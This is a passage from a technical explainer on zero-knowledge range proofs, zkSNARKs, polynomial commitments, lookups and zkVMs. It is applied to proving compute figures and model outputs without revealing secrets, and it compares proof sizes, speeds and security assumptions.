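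This check leaves a gap because it limits the answers, not the committed number itself. For example, a prover can commit to the exponent 1/2, which is a 77-digit number in a group of realistic size. Multiplying it by an even challenge gives a small integer, so the answer looks like an honest one. The sum-of-squares condition can also be met, since for x = 1/2 and B = 15 the sum is 30 = 5² + 2² + 1². The prover therefore succeeds for about half of all challenges, and with the Fiat–Shamir transform it can retry until it gets a suitable one. Sharp repeats the test, but a few repetitions don't stop a prover from cheating with such a small denominator. The resulting guarantee, which Couteau and colleagues call relaxed soundness, binds the prover to a fraction in the range but not necessarily to an integer.

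This hardly matters for one compute figure, since a fraction below the threshold is still below the threshold. But when a regulator adds up the figures for the stages of a training run, the denominators get larger and larger, and after a few additions the total is no longer guaranteed to be small. Couteau and colleagues warn that using Sharp everywhere in place of a normal range proof in confidential payments would lead to concrete attacks.

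Sharp's guarantee becomes a full one if an auditor has seen the figure and vouches that the commitment contains a small integer. Adding one element from an RSA group also gives a full guarantee, but it requires a trusted setup and lengthens the 64-bit proof from 389 to 793 bytes. A third option is to allow only the challenges 0 and 1. Two different challenges then differ by exactly 1, so no fractions arise, but a prover can guess each challenge half the time. Reducing the chance of cheating to 2^−128 takes 128 repetitions, and a 32-bit proof grows from 335 to 1,877 bytes.

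### Larger digits

A number has fewer digits in a larger base. In base 4, 11 is 2 × 4 + 3, so two digits replace the four bits. The prover then has to show that each digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the x(x − 1) check works only for bits.

In 2008, Jan Camenisch, Rafik Chaabouni and abhi shelat published one solution, which uses digital signatures. As Mysten Labs' *Zero-Knowledge Range Proofs* (2023) explains, the verifier signs each permitted digit once and publishes the signatures. The prover commits to its digits and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a signature for each. In base 16, a 64-bit number has sixteen digits, and the verifier publishes sixteen signatures, which every later proof can reuse. The weakness is that anyone who has the signing key could sign 20, or −5, as a digit.

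Bulletproofs++ needs no signatures. Eagen, Kanjalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Bulletproofs++*, have the prover count how often each digit occurs. Take 43, which in base 4 has the digits 3, 2 and 2, lowest first. The verifier picks a random number α after the prover has committed to the digits and the counts, and the prover shows that

1/(α + 3) + 1/(α + 2) + 1/(α + 2) = 1/(α + 3) + 2/(α + 2).

The left-hand side has one term for each digit, and the right-hand side has one for each permitted value, multiplied by its count. The counts of 0 and 1 are zero here. With α = 1, both sides are 11/12. A cheating prover could write 43 as 7 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 16, but the digit 7 would put 1/(α + 7) on the left, and whatever the counts on the right, the two sides would be equal for only a few values of α. zkSNARKs use similar table lookups for their range checks.

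Bulletproofs++ also replaces the inner product of two vectors with the inner product of one vector with itself, which leaves less to fold. A 64-bit range proof is 416 bytes, according to the online glossary of Spark, a Bitcoin payments network.

The earlier Bulletproofs+ is a smaller change that keeps the bits but builds the weights 1, y, y² and so on into the inner product. Together with some other savings, this removes three of the 21 elements. Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Bulletproofs+*, report a proof size of 576 bytes for 64 bits, with about the same amount of computation as the original Bulletproofs. The saving is 96 bytes however many values a proof covers. The cryptocurrency Monero adopted the method in 2022, and Monero (2020) had calculated that it would shrink a typical payment with one input and two outputs from 1.42 to 1.33 kB.

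### Hash chains

To commit to the number 12 with a hash chain, the prover picks a random string r, applies a hash function to it twelve times in a row, and publishes the last output. To show that the number is at least 10, the prover reveals the output after two hashes. The verifier hashes it ten more times and compares the result with the commitment. If the number were 9, the prover would need a string whose hash is r, and nobody can find one.

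A compute threshold is an upper bound, but it is easy to convert into a lower bound. If the figure is 8 and everyone agrees on a maximum of 20, the prover commits to 20 − 8 = 12. Proving that the committed value is at least 10 then proves that the figure is at most 10.

A hash chain doesn't bind its maker to one number, because a chain of twelve hashes is also a chain of five hashes with a later starting point. Someone trustworthy therefore has to make the chain, such as a government that issues a credential with a citizen's age, or an auditor who has measured a training run. The regulator also cannot add hash-chain commitments together.

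Computing 2^64 hashes is impractical, so HashWires uses a separate short hash chain for each digit. Comparing digit by digit can wrongly reject a valid claim, because 30 is at least 19 but its last digit is smaller. For 30, the issuer therefore also commits to 29, whose digits are both at least as large as those of 19. For every threshold up to 30, either 29 or 30 has digits that are all at least as large as the threshold's.

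### Sizes and times

The table also includes two proofs that need a trusted setup. BFGW encodes the bits of the number in a polynomial. When it uses a type of polynomial commitment called KZG, its proof is the same size for every range. Groth16 is a general-purpose zkSNARK, so it treats the range check like any other program. All figures are for one 64-bit value.

| Method | Size (bytes) | Proving (ms) | Verifying (ms) | Setup | Rests on | Processor |
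|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 672 | 12.0 | 2.5 | none | discrete logarithm | AMD EPYC 7443P |
| Bulletproofs+ | 576 | about 12 | about 2 | none | discrete logarithm | Intel i7-10510U |
| Bulletproofs++ | 416 | 4 | 0.9 | none | discrete logarithm | Intel i7-10510U |
| Sharp (relaxed soundness) | 389 | 1.2 | 0.75 | none | discrete logarithm, short exponents | Intel i7, 2.3 GHz (MacBook Pro) |
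| BFGW with KZG | 576 | 12.6 | 5.7 | trusted | discrete logarithm, with pairings | AMD EPYC 7443P |
| Groth16 | 192 | 34.5 | 4 | trusted | stronger assumptions about pairings | AMD EPYC 7443P |
| HashWires, base 16 | 263 | 0.06 | 0.002 | trusted issuer | hash function | AMD EPYC 7443P |

Christ and colleagues ran the tests on the AMD machine, Couteau and colleagues those on the MacBook, and Eagen and colleagues those on the other Intel processor. The times for Bulletproofs+ are estimates based on the speed-ups over Bulletproofs+ that Eagen and colleagues report.

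On the same MacBook, Sharp was about 17 times faster than Bulletproofs to prove and 3 times faster to verify. This comparison is fairer than one across machines, since Bulletproofs took 20.6 ms to prove on the MacBook but only 6.5 ms in another test with faster vector instructions. Sharp loses its size advantage when there are many values, because its proofs grow in proportion to the number of values. A proof for sixteen values takes 1,928 bytes, compared with 928 for Bulletproofs.

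Christ and colleagues write that Groth16 takes roughly ten times as long as the specialised proofs, but in their own measurements it takes only about three times as long as Bulletproofs to prove and less than twice as long to verify. A developer who already uses a zkSNARK for some larger claim can reasonably add the range check to it.

For a declared compute figure on its own, a member of the Bulletproofs family seems best. It needs no trusted setup or issuer, it gives full soundness, and a regulator can still add the commitments together. The original version has the most mature software, which probably matters more than the 256 bytes a later version would save.

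### Two million accounts

Proofs of solvency involve very many numbers. Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, lost most of its customers' funds in 2014. Princeton CITP's *Provisions* recounts that Maxwell had proposed a proof of solvency based on Merkle trees the year before, but that proof revealed at least the exchange's total assets and which addresses it controlled. Exchanges gave this as a reason for not using it. *Provisions*, published in 2015, introduced a proof that hid both the total assets and the addresses.

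For two million customers, a Provisions proof of solvency takes almost 18 GB, of which 13 GB is range proofs. A single aggregated Bulletproof would cut the range proofs to under 2 KB, and Bünz and colleagues estimate that compressing the rest in a similar way would make the whole proof about 300 times smaller.

The computing time doesn't shrink in the same way. Gopalakrishna measured about 173 ms to prove sixteen 64-bit values together on one virtual processor. At that rate, two million values would take six hours, and the verifier's work also grows with the number of customers. An exchange can run this once a month and spread the work over many processors. *Xiezhi*, a solvency system from 2026, aims to keep the whole proof short. It lists Provisions among earlier methods whose proof size and verification time grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

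### Range proofs that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could find discrete logarithms, and its owner could then forge every proof in the table except those of HashWires. The main replacements use lattices. A typical lattice commitment is

c = Ax + Br (mod q),

where A and B are public random matrices, x is the list of the number's bits and r is a random list of zeros and ones. Two different openings of the same c would give a short non-zero vector that the combined matrix turns into zero, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one, even with a quantum computer. Adding two such commitments adds the lists entry by entry, so some "bits" become 2. The sum is then no longer a commitment of the proper form, which makes adding up training stages more awkward than with Pedersen commitments.

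Early lattice range proofs were huge because a cheating prover could pass each round with probability up to two thirds, so it took 219 rounds to bring the chance of passing them all below 2^−128. Newer methods avoid this repetition. In Christ and colleagues' comparison, the smallest proof is 5.9 KB for a 32-bit range, and another is 58 KB for 32 bits and 93 KB for 64 bits.

Smaller lattice proofs exist, but they make a compromise like Sharp's. Nguyen's *Exact Lattice-Based ZKP* puts these approximate proofs at about 3 KB. They show only that the prover knows a short solution for some small multiple of the public value, which is enough for digital signatures. A proof that a secret lies exactly in a given range is much larger.

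The newest figures come from *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (Yeoh, Boddu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a banking ledger that hides amounts, accounts and asset types. It reports averages of 1.87 KB, 4.27 ms to prove and 0.37 ms to verify per asset, for a transaction that covers 1,024 assets. These averages include the other proofs that a transfer needs. The whole transaction takes up about 1.9 MB and takes more than four seconds to prove. The scheme saves space by packing the amounts of many assets into the coefficients of one polynomial, so these averages would not carry over to a proof about a single declared number.

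*Stablecoins in the Quantum Era* (2026), a survey, notes that zero knowledge typically survives quantum attackers, so old Bulletproofs would still reveal nothing. The danger is to proofs made after a quantum computer powerful enough to break Bulletproofs exists, and to old commitments that someone wants to reuse.

### What this means for claims about models

The compute claim from the previous section needs a 672-byte proof. On the hardware in the table, the proof takes about 12 ms to generate and 2.5 ms to verify, so a regulator could check a thousand such claims in a few seconds on one processor core. Even the 93 KB lattice proof is smaller than most photographs. All of this is negligible next to a training run that lasts weeks and costs millions of dollars.

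Range proofs take much longer when a claim covers many numbers. In federated learning, many participants train a model on their own data and submit encrypted weights, which a server averages. One participant could ruin the average by submitting enormous weights. Mysten Labs describes a system called ACORN that uses range proofs to show that every submitted weight is within bounds. At the speed Gopalakrishna measured, ordinary Bulletproofs for ten million 16-bit weights would take a participant about seven and a half hours on one virtual processor.

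For a single declared figure, Gopalakrishna regards the integrity of the source, meaning whether the committed number is the true one, as the main limitation, ahead of the resources that proving requires.

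## How does a zkSNARK prove an arbitrary statement about hidden data?

A range proof shows only that a hidden number lies within a given range. Claims about what a model does need a zkSNARK, because the hidden data go through a long calculation and the proof has to cover every step. zkSNARK stands for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means that the proof is short and that checking it takes far less work than repeating the calculation. Lavin and colleagues point out that a SNARK isn't always zero-knowledge, and one that isn't may leak secret data.

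Suppose a lender scores loan applicants using a secret model with two weights, 3 and 2. An applicant's data are 4 and 5, which the verifier also knows. The score is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22, and the lender wants to prove that it is at least 20 without revealing the weights.

### Constraints

The lender first rewrites the calculation as a circuit, a list of equations over a finite field (here, the whole numbers modulo a prime). Many real systems use a prime of about 254 bits, but this example uses the prime 97. Each equation, called a constraint, sets the product of a left factor and a right factor equal to an output. In the common format R1CS (rank-1 constraint system), the factors and the output can each be a sum of variables with fixed coefficients, so additions take almost no extra work.

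The weights are w1 and w2, the applicant's data are x1 and x2, the two products are u1 and u2, and the binary digits of the surplus over 20 are b0 and b1.

| | Left | Right | Output | With the lender's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w1 | x1 | u1 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 2 | w2 | x2 | u2 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| 3 | u1 + u2 − 20 | 1 | b0 + 2b1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 4 | b0 | b0 − 1 | 0 | 0 × (−1) = 0 |
| 5 | b1 | b1 − 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

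Constraints 4 and 5 force b0 and b1 to be bits, as in a Bulletproof. Two bits can hold a surplus of at most 3, so this circuit accepts scores from 20 to 23. A real circuit would have enough bits for the highest possible score. If the second weight were 1, the score would be 17 and the surplus would be −3, which is 94 modulo 97 and too large for two bits to hold.

A weight could also represent a fraction, as in Sharp (modulo 97, the number 49 acts as one half), so a complete circuit would check that each weight lies in a permitted range. The claim is also uninformative as it stands, because anyone can find some weights that give a score of at least 20. To make it informative, the circuit must also check that the weights match a commitment the lender published earlier.

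A circuit has a fixed shape, so to choose between two results x and y, it computes both and then takes bx + (1 − b)y, where b is a bit. A step repeated a thousand times must appear in the circuit a thousand times, so circuits grow quickly. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (Carolino, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2026) lists typical sizes, from more than a million constraints for anonymous voting to more than a billion for proving that a diagnosis came from a specific approved AI model.

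### One equation between polynomials

Checking the constraints one at a time would reveal the weights and take as long as the original calculation. The lender therefore combines all five into a single equation. It defines L(X) as the only polynomial of degree at most four whose values at X = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are the left factors, 3, 2, 2, 0 and 1. It defines R(X) in the same way from the right factors, 4, 5, 1, −1 and 0, and O(X) from the outputs, 12, 10, 2, 0 and 0.

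The constraints all hold exactly when L(X)R(X) − O(X) is zero at the five points. A polynomial that is zero there is a multiple of Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 5), so the lender has to show that some polynomial H satisfies

L(X)R(X) − O(X) = H(X)Z(X).

The verifier checks this at one random point, say X = 7. Modulo 97, L is 72, R is 82 (from −15) and O is 7 (from −90), so the left-hand side is 72 × 82 − 7 = 5,897, which reduces to 77. On the right-hand side, Z(7) = 720 reduces to 41 and H(7) is 35. Their product is 1,435, which also reduces to 77.

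One point is enough because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. Suppose the second weight is 1 and the lender cheats with b0 = 1 and b1 = −2, which add up to −3. Constraint 5 gives (−2) × (−3) = 6 instead of 0. At X = 5 the left-hand side is 6 but the right-hand side is 0 whatever H the lender picks, so the two sides are different polynomials. Both have degree at most 8, so the chance that they agree at a random point and the lender escapes detection is at most 8/97. In general, a false identity of degree d passes with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. A circuit with a billion constraints has an identity of degree about two billion, so with a 254-bit prime the chance that a false identity passes is below 2^−220.

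The three polynomials also have to come from the same witness, and from this circuit. Otherwise the lender could set all of them to zero, which satisfies the equation and has nothing to do with the model. An honest value of L at 7 is

L(7) = 5w1 − 24w2 + 45(u1 + u2 − 20) − 40b0 + 15b1,

with coefficients that anyone can calculate from the circuit, and R(7) and O(7) have similar formulas in the same variables. Proof systems differ mainly in how they enforce this link.

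The value 72 reveals something about the weights, so the lender disguises it by adding a random multiple of Z(X) to L(X). L keeps its values at the points 1 to 5, because Z is zero there. If the lender adds 3Z(X), the value at 7 becomes 72 + 3 × 41 = 195, which is 1 modulo 97, and H(7) changes from 35 to 87 to compensate. Because the multiple is random, every other value at 7 was equally likely. The lender disguises R and O in the same way.

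### Polynomial commitments

As in a Bulletproof, the lender must fix its polynomials before it learns the random point, but without sending them in full. It does this with a polynomial commitment, a short string that fixes a polynomial and lets the lender later prove the polynomial's value at any point. The proof runs as follows.

1. The lender commits to its polynomials.
2. It hashes the statement and the commitments to get the random point, by the Fiat–Shamir transform.
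3. It publishes the values at that point, with a short proof that each value is correct.
4. The verifier checks these proofs and the equation.

The best-known polynomial commitment scheme is KZG, named after Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg. Its setup picks a secret number s and publishes g, g^s, g^(s²) and so on. To commit to f(X) = X² + 3, the prover multiplies g^(s²) by g³, which gives g^(f(s)) without the prover knowing s. To show that f(2) = 7, the prover factors f(X) − 7 = X² − 4 into (X − 2)(X + 2) and sends g^(s+2). The verifier must then check that f(s) − 7 equals (s − 2)(s + 2) in the exponents. This requires multiplying two hidden exponents, which can be done once using a pairing, an operation that exists on certain elliptic curves. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) notes that the commitment and the proof both have a constant size, so they take no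 more space for a polynomial with a billion coefficients than for this one.

The number s must stay secret, because anyone who knows it can forge proofs. If s is 10, then f(s) = 103, and the correct claim that f(2) = 7 passes the check because 103 − 7 = 8 × 12. But someone who knows s can also forge a proof that f(2) = 15 by sending g^11, because 103 − 15 = 8 × 11. KZG therefore needs a trusted setup. In practice, many people generate the powers together. The first publishes the powers of their own secret, the second raises each of them to the matching power of another secret, and so on, so that s is the product of all the secrets. A forger would need every secret, so forgery is prevented if at least one participant destroys theirs.

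The inner-product argument from Bulletproofs can also serve as a polynomial commitment, because f(z) is the inner product of f's coefficients with (1, z, z², …). It avoids the trusted setup, but the verifier does as much work as in Bulletproofs.

Hash functions also make a trusted setup unnecessary. The prover evaluates the polynomial at several times as many points as its degree requires and publishes the Merkle root of the values. The verifier must then check that the values come from a low-degree polynomial and aren't arbitrary. The FRI protocol does this by folding the polynomial into a shorter one. For example, if f(X) = 5 + 3X + 2X² + X³ and the random challenge is 2, the prover adds twice the coefficient of each odd power to the coefficient of the even power before it. This gives 5 + 2·3 = 11 and 2 + 2·1 = 4, so the new polynomial is 11 + 4Y, where Y stands for X². The prover commits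 to the values of this polynomial in a second Merkle tree and repeats the step until only a constant remains.

The verifier spot-checks the folding. At 1 and −1, f has the values 11 and 3. Their average is 7 and half their difference is 4, and 7 + 2 × 4 = 15, which matches the value of 11 + 4Y at Y = 1. (At other points, the verifier also divides the half-difference by X.) A single check may miss cheating, so the proof contains dozens of checks, each with its Merkle paths, which makes hash-based proofs long.

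### Sum-check

Most provers for neural networks rely on the sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s. A prover uses it to convince a verifier that a polynomial in several variables has a claimed sum over all combinations of zeros and ones. With ℓ variables there are 2^ℓ combinations, but the verifier needs only ℓ rounds and the polynomial's value at one random point (Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues, 2025, *SoK: Lookup Table Arguments*).

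Suppose the lender has a second applicant, with the data 1 and 2 and the score 3 + 4 = 7, and claims that the two applicants' scores add up to 29. Let a be 0 for the first applicant and 1 for the second, and let b be 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The polynomial W(b) = 3 − b gives the weights, 3 at b = 0 and 2 at b = 1. The polynomial D(a, b) = 4 + b − 3a gives the four data points. A polynomial that reproduces a list like this, with no variable raised to a power above 1, is called the list's multilinear extension. The lender's claim is that g(a, b) = W(b)D(a, b) adds up to 29 over the four combinations of a and b.

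1. The lender adds up over b and sends the result as a polynomial in a, which is 22 − 15a. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 22 and 7, add up to 29.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 2. The polynomial gives −8, so the lender now has to show that g(2, 0) + g(2, 1) = −8.
3. The lender sends g(2, b) = (3 − b)(b − 2) = −b² + 5b − 6. The values at 0 and 1 are −6 and −2, which add up to −8.
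4. The verifier picks b = 5, where this polynomial is −6. It calculates D(2, 5) = 3 alone, because the data are public. The lender proves from its polynomial commitment that W(5) = −2, and 3 × (−2) is −6.

If the lender claimed 40, it would have to send a false first line, such as 22 − 4a. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random a the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value (14 instead of −8 at a = 2), and the lender must lie again in the next round. The last step checks the lender's final claim against the committed weights. Over the field modulo 97, the lender's chance of passing with a false total is at most (1 + 2)/97 = 3/97, because the polynomials it sends have degrees 1 and 2.

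The protocol as described is not zero-knowledge, because the first message reveals both scores, which together with the data determine the weights. A zkSNARK therefore masks the messages with random polynomials or sends commitments to the messages instead.

Sum-check suits neural networks because most of their computation is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, and a circuit like the lender's would need a constraint for each. With sum-check, the prover calculates the product as usual, then does extra work roughly proportional to the number of entries, about 17 million per matrix. The protocol takes twelve rounds.

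### Groth16, PLONK and STARKs

Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, produces the shortest proofs in common use. Its setup secretly chooses the point where the equation will be checked and publishes group elements that encode the values of the circuit's polynomials at that point. For each variable, one of these elements combines the variable's contributions to L, R and O. The prover raises each combined element to the power of its variable's value in the witness and multiplies the results, so L, R and O have to come from the same witness. The proof is three group elements, and the verifier uses pairings to check a single equation.

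Because the setup contains the circuit, changing the circuit requires a new setup. A lender who adds a third weight, for example, must organise another ceremony. The lender can make the threshold of 20 a public input, though, and then change it without a new setup.

PLONK, from 2019, needs only one universal setup, which consists of the powers of s up to some maximum size and works for every circuit below it. Since the setup no longer contains the wiring, the proof has to show separately that, for example, the product 12 from the first constraint is the same 12 that enters the sum. The two places get the labels 1 and 2, and the verifier picks random numbers β and γ. If the values are equal, swapping the labels makes no difference:

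(12 + β + γ)(12 + 2β + γ) = (12 + 2β + γ)(12 + β + γ).

If the lender had used 13 in the second position, the two products would differ by β. One long product of this kind covers every wire in the circuit.

STARKs, introduced in 2018, represent the calculation as a table in which each row follows from the previous one by the same rules. The prover treats each column as a polynomial, commits to it with a Merkle tree and uses FRI. STARKs need no trusted setup. Lavin and colleagues list them separately from zkSNARKs, but a non-interactive STARK with zero knowledge fits the definition of a zkSNARK. Sum-check works with any of these commitments, and the choice determines the setup and most of the proof's length.

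| | Groth16 | PLONK with KZG | STARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof size | 128 to 384 bytes | about 500 bytes | 50 to 300 KB |
| Verification | about 8 ms | about 25 ms | usually milliseconds, growing slowly with the calculation |
| Proving | several exponentiations per constraint; 3.6 s for a credential check | more work per constraint than Groth16 | hashing and arithmetic with small numbers; 5.0 s on four GPUs for an Ethereum block |
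| Trusted setup | one per circuit | one for all circuits | none |
| Rests on | elliptic curves with pairings | elliptic curves with pairings | a hash function |

The verification times for Groth16 and PLONK come from *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), which puts a Groth16 proof at 256 bytes. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) measured 384 bytes for a Groth16 proof and 68,564 bytes for a STARK. The Groth16 sizes differ because some curves have longer elements and some software compresses them to half their length. Herbke and colleagues measured the 3.6 seconds for a proof that a digital credential has not been revoked.

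Carolino and colleagues attribute much of the computation in PLONK proving to one operation, in which the prover raises a long list of group elements to 254-bit powers and multiplies the results. Even a circuit with 12 constraints needs a list of 41 elements. In their GPU version, proving time rose steeply once the circuit filled the card's memory, and a well-configured CPU could be faster.

AI developers often change their models' architecture, so holding a setup ceremony for every circuit would be a serious nuisance. PLONK or a hash-based system fits better unless the circuit will stay the same for years.

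### Which assumptions still hold

News from December 2026 makes the bottom row of the table matter more than the differences in size. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation declared a system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash vulnerable to today's computers and urged users to withdraw their money. Tornado Cash, which hides the origin of payments, uses Groth16 proofs on a curve named BN254. The foundation considers ordinary wallets and the Ethereum blockchain safe. Wallets sign with a curve that has no practical pairings, and Ethereum's validators use a larger pairing curve, BLS12-381, so the warning seems to concern BN254 in particular.

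The problem may be wider, as *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that AI models found a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had "found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". A few days earlier, US officials had seen no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026).

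An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms on a curve can recover s from the published g^s, even if the participants destroyed their secrets, and can then forge proofs. BN254 was already a weak choice, with about 100 bits of security (an attack takes about 2^100 steps). Every major zkSNARK library supports it, but new projects should avoid it. If the attack also works on ordinary curves, it affects Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs too, and only proofs that rely on hash functions or lattices would remain. Old Groth16 proofs, like old Bulletproofs, would still hide their witnesses.

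Designers of hash-based systems have often relied on unproven estimates of how much security each spot check adds. If the list of values is four times as long as the polynomial requires, they assumed that each check divides a cheater's chance of success by about four, but mathematicians have proved only a factor of about two. For 100 bits of security, the assumption allows 50 checks, while the proven bound requires 100 and makes the proof nearly twice as long. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that researchers have disproved some of the conjectures behind such estimates, and that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. Designers can avoid this problem by counting only proven security, and the Ethereum Foundation set a target of 128 provable bits with proofs of at most 300 KiB by the end of 2026.

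### Fixed-point numbers

Models use fractions such as 0.3, but circuits work only with whole numbers modulo a prime p. The usual solution is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds. With a scale of 256, 0.3 becomes 77 and 0.7 becomes 179. A negative number such as −0.5 becomes −128, which is represented as p − 128.

Multiplying two encoded numbers also multiplies their scales, so the product 77 × 179 = 13,783 has a scale of 65,536. To return to 256, the prover supplies a quotient of 53 and a remainder of 215, and the circuit checks that 13,783 = 256 × 53 + 215 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 255. The result, 53/256, is about 0.207 instead of 0.21. Larger scales reduce the errors, but the range checks then require more computation.

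The numbers must stay small enough that they don't wrap around modulo the field's prime. Many hash-based systems use 31-bit primes, because computers handle them quickly, and pick their random challenges from a larger extension of the field. A sum of 4,096 products of 16-bit numbers can reach 2^44, so a circuit using a 31-bit prime has to split it into smaller parts, while one using a 254-bit prime can hold it whole.

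Such a proof covers the integer version of the model, whose answers can differ slightly from those of the floating-point version that customers use. When a score is close to a threshold, the two versions' scores can fall on different sides of it.

### Lookup tables

Neural networks also use functions that are not made of additions and multiplications. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Building an exponential out of constraints would take a lot of computation. It takes less to publish a table of the exponential's inputs and outputs and prove that every pair the prover used is in the table. This kind of proof is called a lookup argument.

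For the scores 2 and 1, the circuit first subtracts the larger from both, which leaves 0 and −1 and does not change the probabilities. At a scale of 256, the table contains the pairs (0, 256) and (−256, 94), since e^0 = 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.368. The outputs sum to 350. The first probability, at the same scale, is 256 × 256 divided by 350, for which the prover supplies the quotient 187 and the remainder 86. That gives 187/256, or about 0.730, compared with an exact value of 0.731.

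To check the pairs, the verifier picks a random β, which is used to turn each pair into one number, the input plus β times the output. The prover then uses the same sum of reciprocals that Bulletproofs++ uses for digits to show that all these numbers occur in the table. If a prover claimed that e^(−1) is 200/256, that pair would not be in the table. Range checks work the same way, with a table of the permitted numbers. A 16-bit check takes 17 constraints if the circuit splits the number into bits, but only one lookup with a table.

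A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, and one for 32-bit inputs would have more than four billion. The prover can avoid the larger table for the exponential because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b. It can split the input into a high and a low half, look up each half in a table of 65,536 rows, and multiply the results. Hafezi and colleagues find that good methods for very large tables all need either some structure like this or preprocessing that is impractical at such sizes.

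### Recursion

Verifying a proof is a calculation, so a prover can write the verification as a circuit and prove that it accepts another proof. This technique, called recursion, lets a developer split a long calculation into pieces and prove them at the same time on different machines. Each proof shows that its piece takes the calculation from a stated starting state to a stated ending state. A further proof shows that two neighbouring proofs are valid and that the second piece starts in the state where the first ends. Proofs are combined this way until one proof covers the whole calculation.

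The verifier of a hash-based proof mostly computes hashes, and ordinary hash functions take many constraints in a circuit. SHA-256 takes about 25,000, according to *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, while Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits, takes about 250. Even so, recursion can take as long as the rest of the work. In 2025, ZKsync, a project for cheaper payments on Ethereum, took about 17 seconds to prove an average Ethereum block on one GPU without recursion and 35 seconds with it. Folding schemes reduce this work by merging two claims into one with a random challenge, so the prover only has to prove the last claim in full.

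Recursion can also shorten a proof. Many systems produce a long STARK proof and then use Groth16 to prove that it is valid. The final proof is a few hundred bytes, but it relies on the trusted setup and elliptic curve that STARKs avoid.

### Virtual machines

Writing circuits by hand is slow and error-prone. A zkVM avoids this by using one fixed circuit for a whole processor, usually RISC-V. The lender would write its scoring rule in an ordinary language such as Rust and compile it. The zkVM runs the compiled program with the weights as a private input, records every step, and proves that each instruction was executed correctly and that each memory read returned the value last written to that address. Much of this proof relies on lookup arguments. The verifier needs a hash of the compiled program.

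The best measurements come from Ethereum, a blockchain on which thousands of computers repeat the calculations in every block. A new block appears every 12 seconds, and if a proof arrived in time, the computers could check it instead of repeating the calculations. The Ethereum Foundation's *realtime proving* (2025) calls for hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kW, and for proofs that need no trusted setup.

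The hardware needed to prove an Ethereum block within seconds has shrunk very fast. In May 2025, Succinct's zkVM SP1 Hypercube needed 200 GPUs to prove a block in 10.3 seconds on average, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. The system is based on sum-check and lookups, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum hitting real-time zk-proof milestone is ‘ZK man on the moon moment’*. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that a later version proved 99.7% of blocks in under 12 seconds with 16 GPUs. In July 2026, *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reported an average of 5.0 seconds on four GPUs for a preview version of OpenVM, with 100 bits of provable security and proofs under 300 kB. By October, ZKsync had proved 99% of 7,200 consecutive blocks within ten seconds on a single GPU,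 according to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving*. The GPUs and blocks varied between tests, but that variation is far too small to explain the drop from 200 GPUs to one.

Proving a program in a zkVM is still much slower than running it on a processor. ZKsync's 2025 zkVM proved 21.8 million processor cycles per second on one data-centre GPU. An ordinary processor core runs about three billion cycles per second, so the GPU needed more than two minutes to prove one second of a single core's work. This hardly matters for a scoring rule with a thousand weights, which takes a few thousand cycles. Language models need specialised provers, such as the FlashProve system in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

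Speed records on Ethereum are also weak evidence that a zkVM keeps data secret. The blocks are public, so the proofs only have to be sound and short, and some zkVMs add zero knowledge only in a final wrapping step. A developer with secret weights has to check that the version it uses hides them.

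## How is a zkSNARK tied to a commitment published earlier?

The lender's proof is informative only if it shows that the circuit used the weights in a commitment the lender published earlier. Cryptographers call this commit-and-prove. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system in which the public statement includes the commitment, and the prover shows that it knows a witness that fits both the commitment and the claim.

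Bulletproofs are tied to the earlier commitment by design, because the verifier's equation contains the Pedersen commitment. Most zkSNARKs make a new commitment to the witness for every proof, in a form that depends on the circuit. A developer can connect such a proof to an older commitment in three ways, and for a large model the extra work differs between them by a factor of hundreds.

### Hashing the weights inside the circuit

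The simplest way is to publish a salted hash of the weights, then have the circuit take the weights and salt as private inputs, hash them and compare the result with the published hash. Any proof system can do this, and an auditor who is later allowed to see the weights file and the salt can check the hash with standard software.

Computing a SHA-256 hash inside the circuit takes many constraints because SHA-256 shifts and combines individual bits, so the circuit needs separate variables for the bits at almost every step. Each 64-byte block takes about 25,000 constraints. A model with one billion two-byte parameters fills 31.25 million blocks, which makes about 780 billion constraints. Producing one token with that model takes about one billion multiplications, so the hash would be hundreds of times larger than the calculation it is supposed to authenticate.

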